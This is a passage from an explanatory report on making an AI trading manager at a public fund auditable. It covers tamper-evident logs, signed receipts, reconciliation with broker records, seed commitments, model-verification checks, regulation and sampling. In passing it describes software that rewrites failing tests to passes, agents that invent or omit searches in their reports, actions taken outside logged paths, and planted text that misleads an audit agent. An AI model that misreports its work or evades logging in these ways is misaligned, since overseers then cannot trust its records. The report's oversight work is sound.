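These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the error rates may not apply to trading. False alarms are also a risk. In an earlier test, the rules named in advance flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because of one harmless condition that the researchers had not allowed for in every record format.

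The ledger's position also matters. In a further test, the agent's software changed failing test results to passes before the model saw them, so the log of the model's traffic contained the false results. The log of the programs that had run revealed the change in all 11 cases where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if the fund's software fed the AI manager a false Eastmoor price, a log of the model's inputs would contain that false price, and only the price supplier's records would show that it was wrong.

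A fund that runs its own ledger could rewrite it along with the other records. If the fund rents its model, though, the vendor may keep its own copy of every call, which an outsider could check against the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved one vendor's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly.

### Numbers that leave a gap

Numbering the decisions is a simpler protection. If the log goes from D-417 to D-419, the reviewer knows to ask for D-418. But if the fund assigns the numbers afterwards, it can drop an embarrassing decision and renumber the rest, so a system outside the manager's control has to assign each number before anyone knows the result.

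In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) committed to a list of 30 experimental runs with AI agents before any of them started, so a checker could later see whether the saved records covered the whole list. A fund could declare each morning that its manager will make decisions D-401 to D-440. Every number would then need a recorded outcome, even if it was "no trade" or "software failed".

The software should also save the record before it acts. In *CATP*, the system does not release an action if it can't store the record. For a fund, a full disk could therefore stop a trade, which could be costly on a bad day in the market. The fund would need an emergency procedure with its own log.

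### Receipts signed by the receiver

The receiver of each tool call can also keep a record of it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the receiver sign a receipt for each call with a key that neither the agent nor the fund holds. The receipt includes the time, the result status, and hashes of the request and the answer. The receiver encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read the contents, then adds it to a public log built as a hash tree.

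On the Wednesday of the Eastmoor sale, the news supplier would have signed a receipt for the search "Eastmoor regulator, last 24 hours". If someone later changed the fund's log to show a search of the last seven days, the hash of the altered request would not match the receipt.

Each receipt is 467 bytes, and the receiver can create it in about 0.45 milliseconds. If an AI manager made 50,000 decisions a day with a dozen calls each, the day's receipts would total about 280 megabytes, and the fund could verify them in a little over three minutes of computing time. Ren and colleagues include such receipts among the methods that could produce evidence strong enough for independent review.

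The value of a signed record depends heavily on who signs it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes receipts that the agent's own software signs, one for each tool call. They can reveal when a model invents a search or leaves one out of its report. But Figuera points out that they don't protect against a dishonest fund, because the fund controls the signing software.

Receivers' receipts also have gaps. An agent that makes no call leaves no receipt, and a receiver could withhold a receipt or help the fund falsify one. A proof from the hash tree shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log's operator returned every matching receipt. A log entry also doesn't prove that the receiver accepted the message. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) reports tests in which ten requests left log entries even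 though the system then refused them.

The biggest obstacle is adoption. Figuera reported in mid-2026 that no service issued such receipts, and services have little reason to start unless customers or regulators insist. A large fund could ask for them in its contracts with data suppliers.

### Comparing the fund's orders with the broker's

The broker and the exchange already keep independent records of orders. A reviewer can reconcile these with the fund's log by matching them item by item in both directions. Here are four orders from one invented day.

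| Order | Fund's log | Broker's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-7731 | Sell 1,200,000 Eastmoor | Sell 1,200,000 Eastmoor | Match |
| P-7732 | Sell 400,000 Pellmore Water | Sell 400,000 Pellmore Water | Match |
| P-7733 | Buy 50,000 Northgate Rail | Nothing | The order never arrived, or the log entry is false |
| P-7734 | Nothing | Buy 80,000 Tarn Gas | The log is missing an order, or someone else used the account |

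A reviewer who started from the fund's log would never find the last order, and one who did find it couldn't explain it without knowing who sent it. Zhao describes a similar case where a mail server's records show four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The fund can avoid much of this doubt by giving the AI manager its own broker log-in that no employee shares.

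Approvals need an independent record too. In Zhao's example, an agent's own chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. Zhao counts this as a breach of a policy that requires that approval. Okafor's approval would be much better evidence if a separate system recorded it with the stock, the quantity and the lowest price.

Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. If the fund claims that a person approved every order over $25 million, one such order without an approval refutes the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, the reviewer has to match every order over $25 million in the broker's records to an approval. When a record is missing, Zhao recommends calling the claim undecidable and naming the missing record, which is fairer than assuming innocence or guilt.

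Regulators could also compare both sets of records with the Consolidated Audit Trail. But reconciliation only covers what the fund sent out, so it can't check the manager's notes or its decisions not to trade.

### Fixing the rule and the random draws in advance

A complete and unaltered log can still describe a run that someone chose for its result. Suppose someone at the fund wants to sell a stock that the AI manager would sell in only 3 percent of runs. If they ran the manager with 100 different random seeds, the chance of at least one sale would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. They could then save a run that produced a sale and delete the others. An auditor who reran it with the saved seed would get the same sale.

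*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) shows how to prevent this kind of cheating, using the US lottery for immigrant visas as an example. Its main tool is the commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The decision-maker publishes a short code calculated from a file and a secret key. The code reveals nothing about the file, but once the decision-maker discloses the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the code. The same procedure might work for an AI manager.

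1. Before trading starts, the fund publishes a commitment to its version manifest and another to a secret random number.
2. An independent source then publishes a random number of its own. The US standards agency NIST runs such a service.
3. The software combines the two numbers with the decision's number, D-418, to get the seed.
4. After the decision, the fund publishes commitments to the inputs and the output.
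5. If someone disputes the decision, the fund discloses the files and keys to an auditor, who reruns it.

The fund can't choose a convenient seed, because it fixed its own number before it could know the other one. Kroll and colleagues warn that a decision-maker could also work out the coming random values and reorder its decisions to suit them. Including the decision number prevents this only if the fund assigns those numbers in advance as well.

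A fund could still refuse to disclose a file or claim to have lost the key, but the commitment would prove that something was missing. A US court may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it if that party meant to keep it from the other side.

The auditor may not need to see the files. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The fund could use one to prove that the committed model, applied to the committed inputs and seed, gives the committed output. With or without such a proof, the procedure requires deterministic inference, so it suits a fund that runs its own model. A fund that rents its model can commit only to the name of the model it requested.

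### Did the stated model produce the output?

A vendor could save money by secretly serving a cheaper model under the same name. Since 2024, researchers have developed several ways to check for this.

DiFR, the 2025 method mentioned earlier, reruns the prompt on a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and measures how far the recorded tokens depart from those the copy would produce. In tests on models whose weights had been rounded to four bits, a common way to cut costs, DiFR compared 300 tokens from a rounded model with 300 from an unrounded one. It ranked the rounded model as more suspicious over 99.9 percent of the time. The vendor does no extra work, but the checker has to run the model.

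TOPLOC, another method from 2025, has the vendor save a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activity. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. TOPLOC made no errors when its developers tested it by changing the model, the prompt or the number format.

If a check wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 genuine outputs, an auditor who tested 50,000 outputs a day would still have about 50 false alarms to investigate. The auditor should therefore respond to a flag by testing more outputs from the same day before accusing the vendor.

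Both methods require the weights, so for a closed model the vendor would have to let an independent auditor run the check. Someone without the weights can only compare samples of text. Model Equality Testing, a statistical test from 2024, typically detected an altered model about 77 percent of the time with ten samples per prompt. In a trial of the test on 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models, 11 gave measurably different output from Meta's original weights. A fund could save a few hundred answers when it validates a model and repeat the comparison every week. This could show that the model had changed, but not which model made the Eastmoor decision.

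Zero-knowledge proofs would let a vendor prove which weights it used without revealing them, provided it had published a commitment to those weights. However, the proofs take a lot of computation. A 2024 system called zkLLM could prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a far smaller model, in under 25 seconds. At 15 minutes each, 50,000 proofs a day would need about 520 machines running around the clock, and the largest models have many times more weights. For now, a fund could reasonably ask for such proofs only for a few disputed decisions and use statistical checks for the rest.

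### Genuine records of a false report

The Eastmoor sale could pass every one of these checks even though the report that the regulator would cut Eastmoor's return was false. The news supplier's receipt would prove delivery of item N-9027 on Monday morning, and the lodged hash would prove that nobody had altered the note about it. The vendor could prove that its model wrote the order, a separate system would confirm Okafor's approval, and the broker's record would match the fund's. The reviewer discovered that the report was false only by asking the news agency.

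The checks also can't establish that the decision was sound. Kroll and colleagues caution that proving a program follows its specification doesn't show that the specification is good. If the fund's policy lets the manager sell 40 percent of a holding because of one unconfirmed story, a perfect set of proofs would show that the manager complied with the policy, but the trustees would have to judge the policy themselves. The record of an approval also can't show what Okafor understood, so the trustees would have to ask Okafor.

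## What do current rules require of an AI manager, and what would a public auditor still lack?

Current rules require few records for an AI manager beyond those for any trading algorithm, and most of these rules apply to banks, brokers and investment firms rather than public funds. A public auditor could expect to find order records and, in some European cases, a log of material changes. Whether the auditor could also see the manager's prompts and memory, or rerun the model, would depend on what the fund had saved and what its contracts allowed.

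### US bank guidance that leaves AI agents out

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, covers validation, monitoring and vendors' products. It doesn't cover generative or agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the three regulators.

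The guidance would cover only part of an AI manager. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. If a bank's AI manager used a conventional statistical program to estimate Eastmoor's expected return, the guidance would cover that program but not the language model that read the estimate and decided to sell.

The guidance excludes AI agents, but a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* says a bank's own risk management should guide its controls on tools the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance is not enforceable even for the tools it does cover, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It would affect a public fund only if a bank managed the fund's money.

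The regulators reasonably argue that detailed guidance on agents would soon be out of date, and they plan to ask for information on how banks use agents. Britain and Canada, by contrast, apply their model risk principles to AI models that inform business decisions, as Ren and colleagues point out, although the Canadian guideline doesn't take effect until May 2027.

### What European and US market supervisors expect

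Under ESMA's February 2026 briefing, an investment firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. The firm's contract with the supplier should let it review data, testing documentation and records, and stop the trading without the supplier's consent. A firm that rents a language model can always stop sending it prompts, but the vendor is unlikely to let it review the training data or serving software.

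ESMA also expects trading algorithms to be explainable and firms to be able to explain how AI affects their decisions, but it doesn't specify what counts as an explanation. A firm might offer the reasons its AI manager wrote down, which are weak evidence of why the manager traded.

In the United States, FINRA's latest annual oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, is the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's report reminds firms that their existing obligations apply to generative AI. Ren and colleagues note that it warns of agents acting beyond their user's authority or intent, and that FINRA expects testing, monitoring and human oversight. FINRA was still learning about the technology in January 2026, when it invited firms to describe how they were approaching agents (InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags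 rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026)).

### The AI Act's logs

The EU AI Act's logging rule applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, or to monitoring the system in use. Article 12 specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

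Trading is not on the high-risk list, although ESMA notes that the list is reviewed annually. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classifies decisions on unemployment benefits, credit scores for mortgages and life insurance pricing as high-risk. If a social security fund used one AI system to judge benefit claims and another to invest its reserves, only the first would need these logs.

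Even the first system wouldn't need them yet, because a European Union regulation signed on 8 July 2026 set 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the listed high-risk uses. Older systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 19, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Financial institutions have to keep them with the records that financial law already requires, which can mean keeping them much longer. On 7 April 2027, a fund bound only by the six-month minimum could delete the log of the Eastmoor sale, possibly before auditors had finished with the 2026 accounts. The Act requires technical documentation to be kept for at least ten years, according to a guide by Fluxpoint Studios, so an auditor could still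 have a thorough description of a system after the logs of what it did had been deleted.

### Which rules would reach a public fund?

The answer depends on who runs the AI manager and how its orders reach the market.

| Arrangement | Who has to comply | Records an auditor could count on |
|---|---|---|
| An EU investment firm runs the manager | The firm | Order records, test documents and a log of material changes |
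| The fund runs the manager and trades over an EU broker's direct connection | The broker, which answers for the fund's compliance | The broker's order records, and whatever it requires the fund to keep |
| The fund runs the manager and is itself a member of an EU exchange | The fund, under the main algorithmic trading rules | Much the same as for an investment firm |
| A US investment adviser runs the manager | The adviser, under the SEC's record-keeping rule for advisers | A memorandum of each order, including who recommended it |
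| A US public fund runs the manager | The broker, for its own records | The broker's order records |

The last row has the largest gap. A US state pension fund that built its own AI manager would not be a bank, a broker or an ordinary investment adviser, so none of these rules would require it to save note M-311 or manifest V-62. State law or the fund's own board could impose that requirement.

Ren and colleagues found that no supervisory text prescribes a record format for agents or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its decisions. Broker record-keeping rules and the AI Act also do not make clear whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, memory changes and reasoning as records.

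### What a public auditor would ask for

A public audit office gets its powers from its own statute, so it can usually ask a fund for records that no securities rule requires. Audit offices have also published guidance on examining AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, issued an accountability framework in 2021 that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK first published *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a white paper for public auditors, in 2020.

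Both guides predate the current trading agents, but some of their recommendations still fit well. GAO's framework, for example, calls for a catalogue of a system's model and non-model components with their operating settings, which is close to a version manifest. An auditor applying GAO's four headings to the fund that sold Eastmoor might produce a list like this.

| Heading | Documents and data | Access | Likely gap |
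|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The mandate, the approval rules and the vendor's contract | Interviews with J. Okafor and the trustees | The contract may give the auditor no rights |
| Data | Prices, news items, and every version of each memory note | The full text the manager read | The news supplier's licence may forbid sharing it |
| Performance | Version manifests, test results, and all decisions, including decisions not to trade | Permission to run the manager again | The vendor may have retired the model |
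| Monitoring | Changes, alerts, overrides and repairs | Separate records from the broker and custodian bank | A fault nobody noticed leaves no alert |

The vendor is the hardest party to reach, because an audit office's powers often cover only the public body and its direct contractors. The fund could write ESMA's expectations for outsourcing into its contract and extend them to its auditor. The auditor could then see test documents and records by right, but the fund would need to add a right to rerun the model.

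The July 2026 regulation gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises directly. The Office can order an operator to explain a system, give access to it and retain data, and it can copy records during an inspection. The power to order data retention would probably help a public auditor most, because the auditor could stop a routine deletion as soon as someone questioned a trade.

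### Keeping records for as long as the investment

Europe's five-year retention period is too short for some of a public fund's investments. Suppose the AI manager buys a stake in a toll-road company in 2026, the fund sells it at a heavy loss in 2046, and an auditor then asks about the purchase. The fund could have deleted the record fifteen years earlier, in 2031.

A better rule would start the five-year retention period when the fund sells the last of the holding. It would cover the purchase, the later decisions to keep the shares, and the memory notes and versions behind them. Nobody can know in 2026 which holdings will last twenty years, so the simplest policy is to keep everything for 25 years. At the earlier estimate of 2.5 terabytes a year, that comes to 63 terabytes and costs about $1,260 a month.

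The fund probably couldn't run the same model in 2046, even if it had kept the weights. So when it makes a large, long-term purchase, it should run the replays immediately, with and without the main inputs.

Early replays cover only the questions someone thinks to ask in 2026. An auditor in 2046 might want to know whether the manager had allowed for a fall in car ownership. The auditor could check whether the saved inputs mentioned the subject, but could no longer test whether a warning would have changed the manager's decision.

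Old records can also contain staff names and commercial secrets, and a bigger archive is a more attractive target for thieves. These risks justify replacing names with codes and restricting access to the archive, but they are weak reasons to delete the only explanation of an investment the public still owns.

### Letting an auditor in without giving away the strategy

An AI manager's records could help other traders profit at the fund's expense. Someone who read the Eastmoor record would learn that the manager may sell 40 percent of a holding after one unconfirmed story. They could sell Eastmoor shares, plant another false story, and buy the shares back after the fund's selling lowered the price.

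A fund could limit this danger in several ways.

| Method | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed access: outsiders see records after a set period | Orders in progress and recent positions | The manager may still behave the same way when the records come out |
| Secure room: auditors read everything but can't take copies away freely | Prompts, memory and weights | The fund may control what the room contains and see what the auditors search for |
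| Published summary: the public sees totals and findings | Nearly all the details | Readers can't check it themselves |

These methods suit different readers. A delay works for the public because information about a completed order soon loses most of its value to other traders, but delaying the auditor's access would be a mistake. If the AI manager had run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 90-day delay after the Eastmoor sale would have ended on 5 January 2027, five weeks after Anthropic retired the model.

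The auditor should instead have immediate access in a secure room, preferably one run by the audit office. The auditor could compare the records with hashes the fund lodged earlier to see whether anyone had altered them on the way in. The auditor also has to be able to keep the evidence behind a finding, or the fund could dispute a finding that nobody could check. When the fund and the auditor can't agree on what may leave the room, someone else has to decide. The July 2026 regulation addresses a related problem by letting a company under investigation negotiate access to the AI Office's file, with limits to protect other parties' business secrets. If negotiations fail, the AI Office sets the terms. A public fund would need a more neutral referee, such as a court, because the auditor is one of the parties.

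The public summary could give the number of decisions, the number the auditor examined, the faults found and what the fund did about them.

### How many decisions should the auditor read?

A manager that makes 50,000 decisions a day makes 12.6 million a year, so the auditor has to take a sample. Suppose 1 percent of decisions have a particular fault. A random decision is free of it with probability 0.99, and *n* random decisions are all free of it with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, the auditor needs

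1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

or 299 decisions. Rarer faults require larger samples.

| Share of decisions with the fault | Random decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The sample size hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so this method takes little work even when a manager makes many of them. But finding no instance of the fault in a sample of 299 shows only that it probably affects less than 1 percent of decisions. In a year with 12.6 million decisions, it could still affect more than 100,000.

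The calculation also assumes that the auditor always recognises the fault. An auditor who spots it only half the time needs 598 decisions. The sample also has to come from the whole year. Suppose the faulty decisions all came from one bad version that ran on 1 percent of trading days. An auditor who chose three days at random and read 100 decisions from each would have only about a 3 percent chance of picking a day when that version ran.

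The false report about Eastmoor affected three of the four orders that the reviewer tested. If it affected no other decisions that year, a random sample of 299 decisions would have about a 0.007 percent chance of including any of the three. The auditor should therefore also examine every order above a certain size, such as the $25 million at which the fund requires a person's approval, and every decision near a version change or an override. The random sample is still necessary because it can catch faults that nobody thought to look for. The fund shouldn't choose the sample, which must come from a list that includes decisions not to trade.

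Ren and colleagues suggest that a firm decide how closely to examine an agent by rating its risk from what it does, including which tools it calls, how large its orders are and how often people override it. A manager that began trading twice as often after a change of prompt would get a new rating even if its official description stayed the same. None of the studies they reviewed rates an agent this way.

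### An AI auditor that can't change the records

A person who spent three hours on each decision would need about 22 working weeks to examine 299 decisions. Ren and colleagues propose giving much of this work to an audit agent, an AI system that examines another AI system's records.

The design has three layers. Ordinary fixed-rule software keeps the decision records, runs the replays and compares the manager's positions with the broker's. An audit agent, which can read this material but can't change it, picks out decisions that need attention, builds timelines and drafts findings. It must cite the records behind each finding and grade their strength. A person in internal audit, or a supervisor, then checks the cited records and signs off.

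For the Eastmoor sale, the software would link the order to note M-311, the audit agent would draft a finding that the sale was based on an old news story, and the person would check the story with the news agency.

The separation is sensible, but nobody has tested the whole design. Ren and colleagues propose two trials. In the first, the audit agent would compare the justifications published in a live contest such as Alpha Arena with the trades recorded on a blockchain. Researchers would compare the agent's findings with those of the fixed-rule software alone, since an agent that adds nothing to the software isn't worth the risk. In the second, researchers would plant known faults in a simulated trading history and count how many of the affected decisions the agent found.

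An audit agent from a different model family is less likely to have the same blind spots as the manager, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may still share some. The audit agent also has to read material that the manager wrote or collected, so a misleading note could fool both, and someone could plant text in a news item to influence them.

The strongest objection is that people tend to trust automated advice, which weakens human sign-off, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They propose directing the reviewer to the cited records instead of the agent's summary. This helps when the agent reports a fault, because the reviewer has something to check, but it helps much less when the agent clears a decision. If the agent flags 12 of 299 decisions and the reviewer opens only those 12, nobody will notice a fault in the other 287.

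An audit office could measure both problems by planting faults. If the agent finds all of 59 randomly chosen planted faults, it probably misses fewer than 5 percent of faults of that kind. To test the reviewers, the office could slip false findings and wrongly cleared decisions into the agent's drafts and count how many the reviewers sign. It should also have them judge some decisions before they see the agent's draft, to see how often the draft changes their minds and whether their judgments improve.
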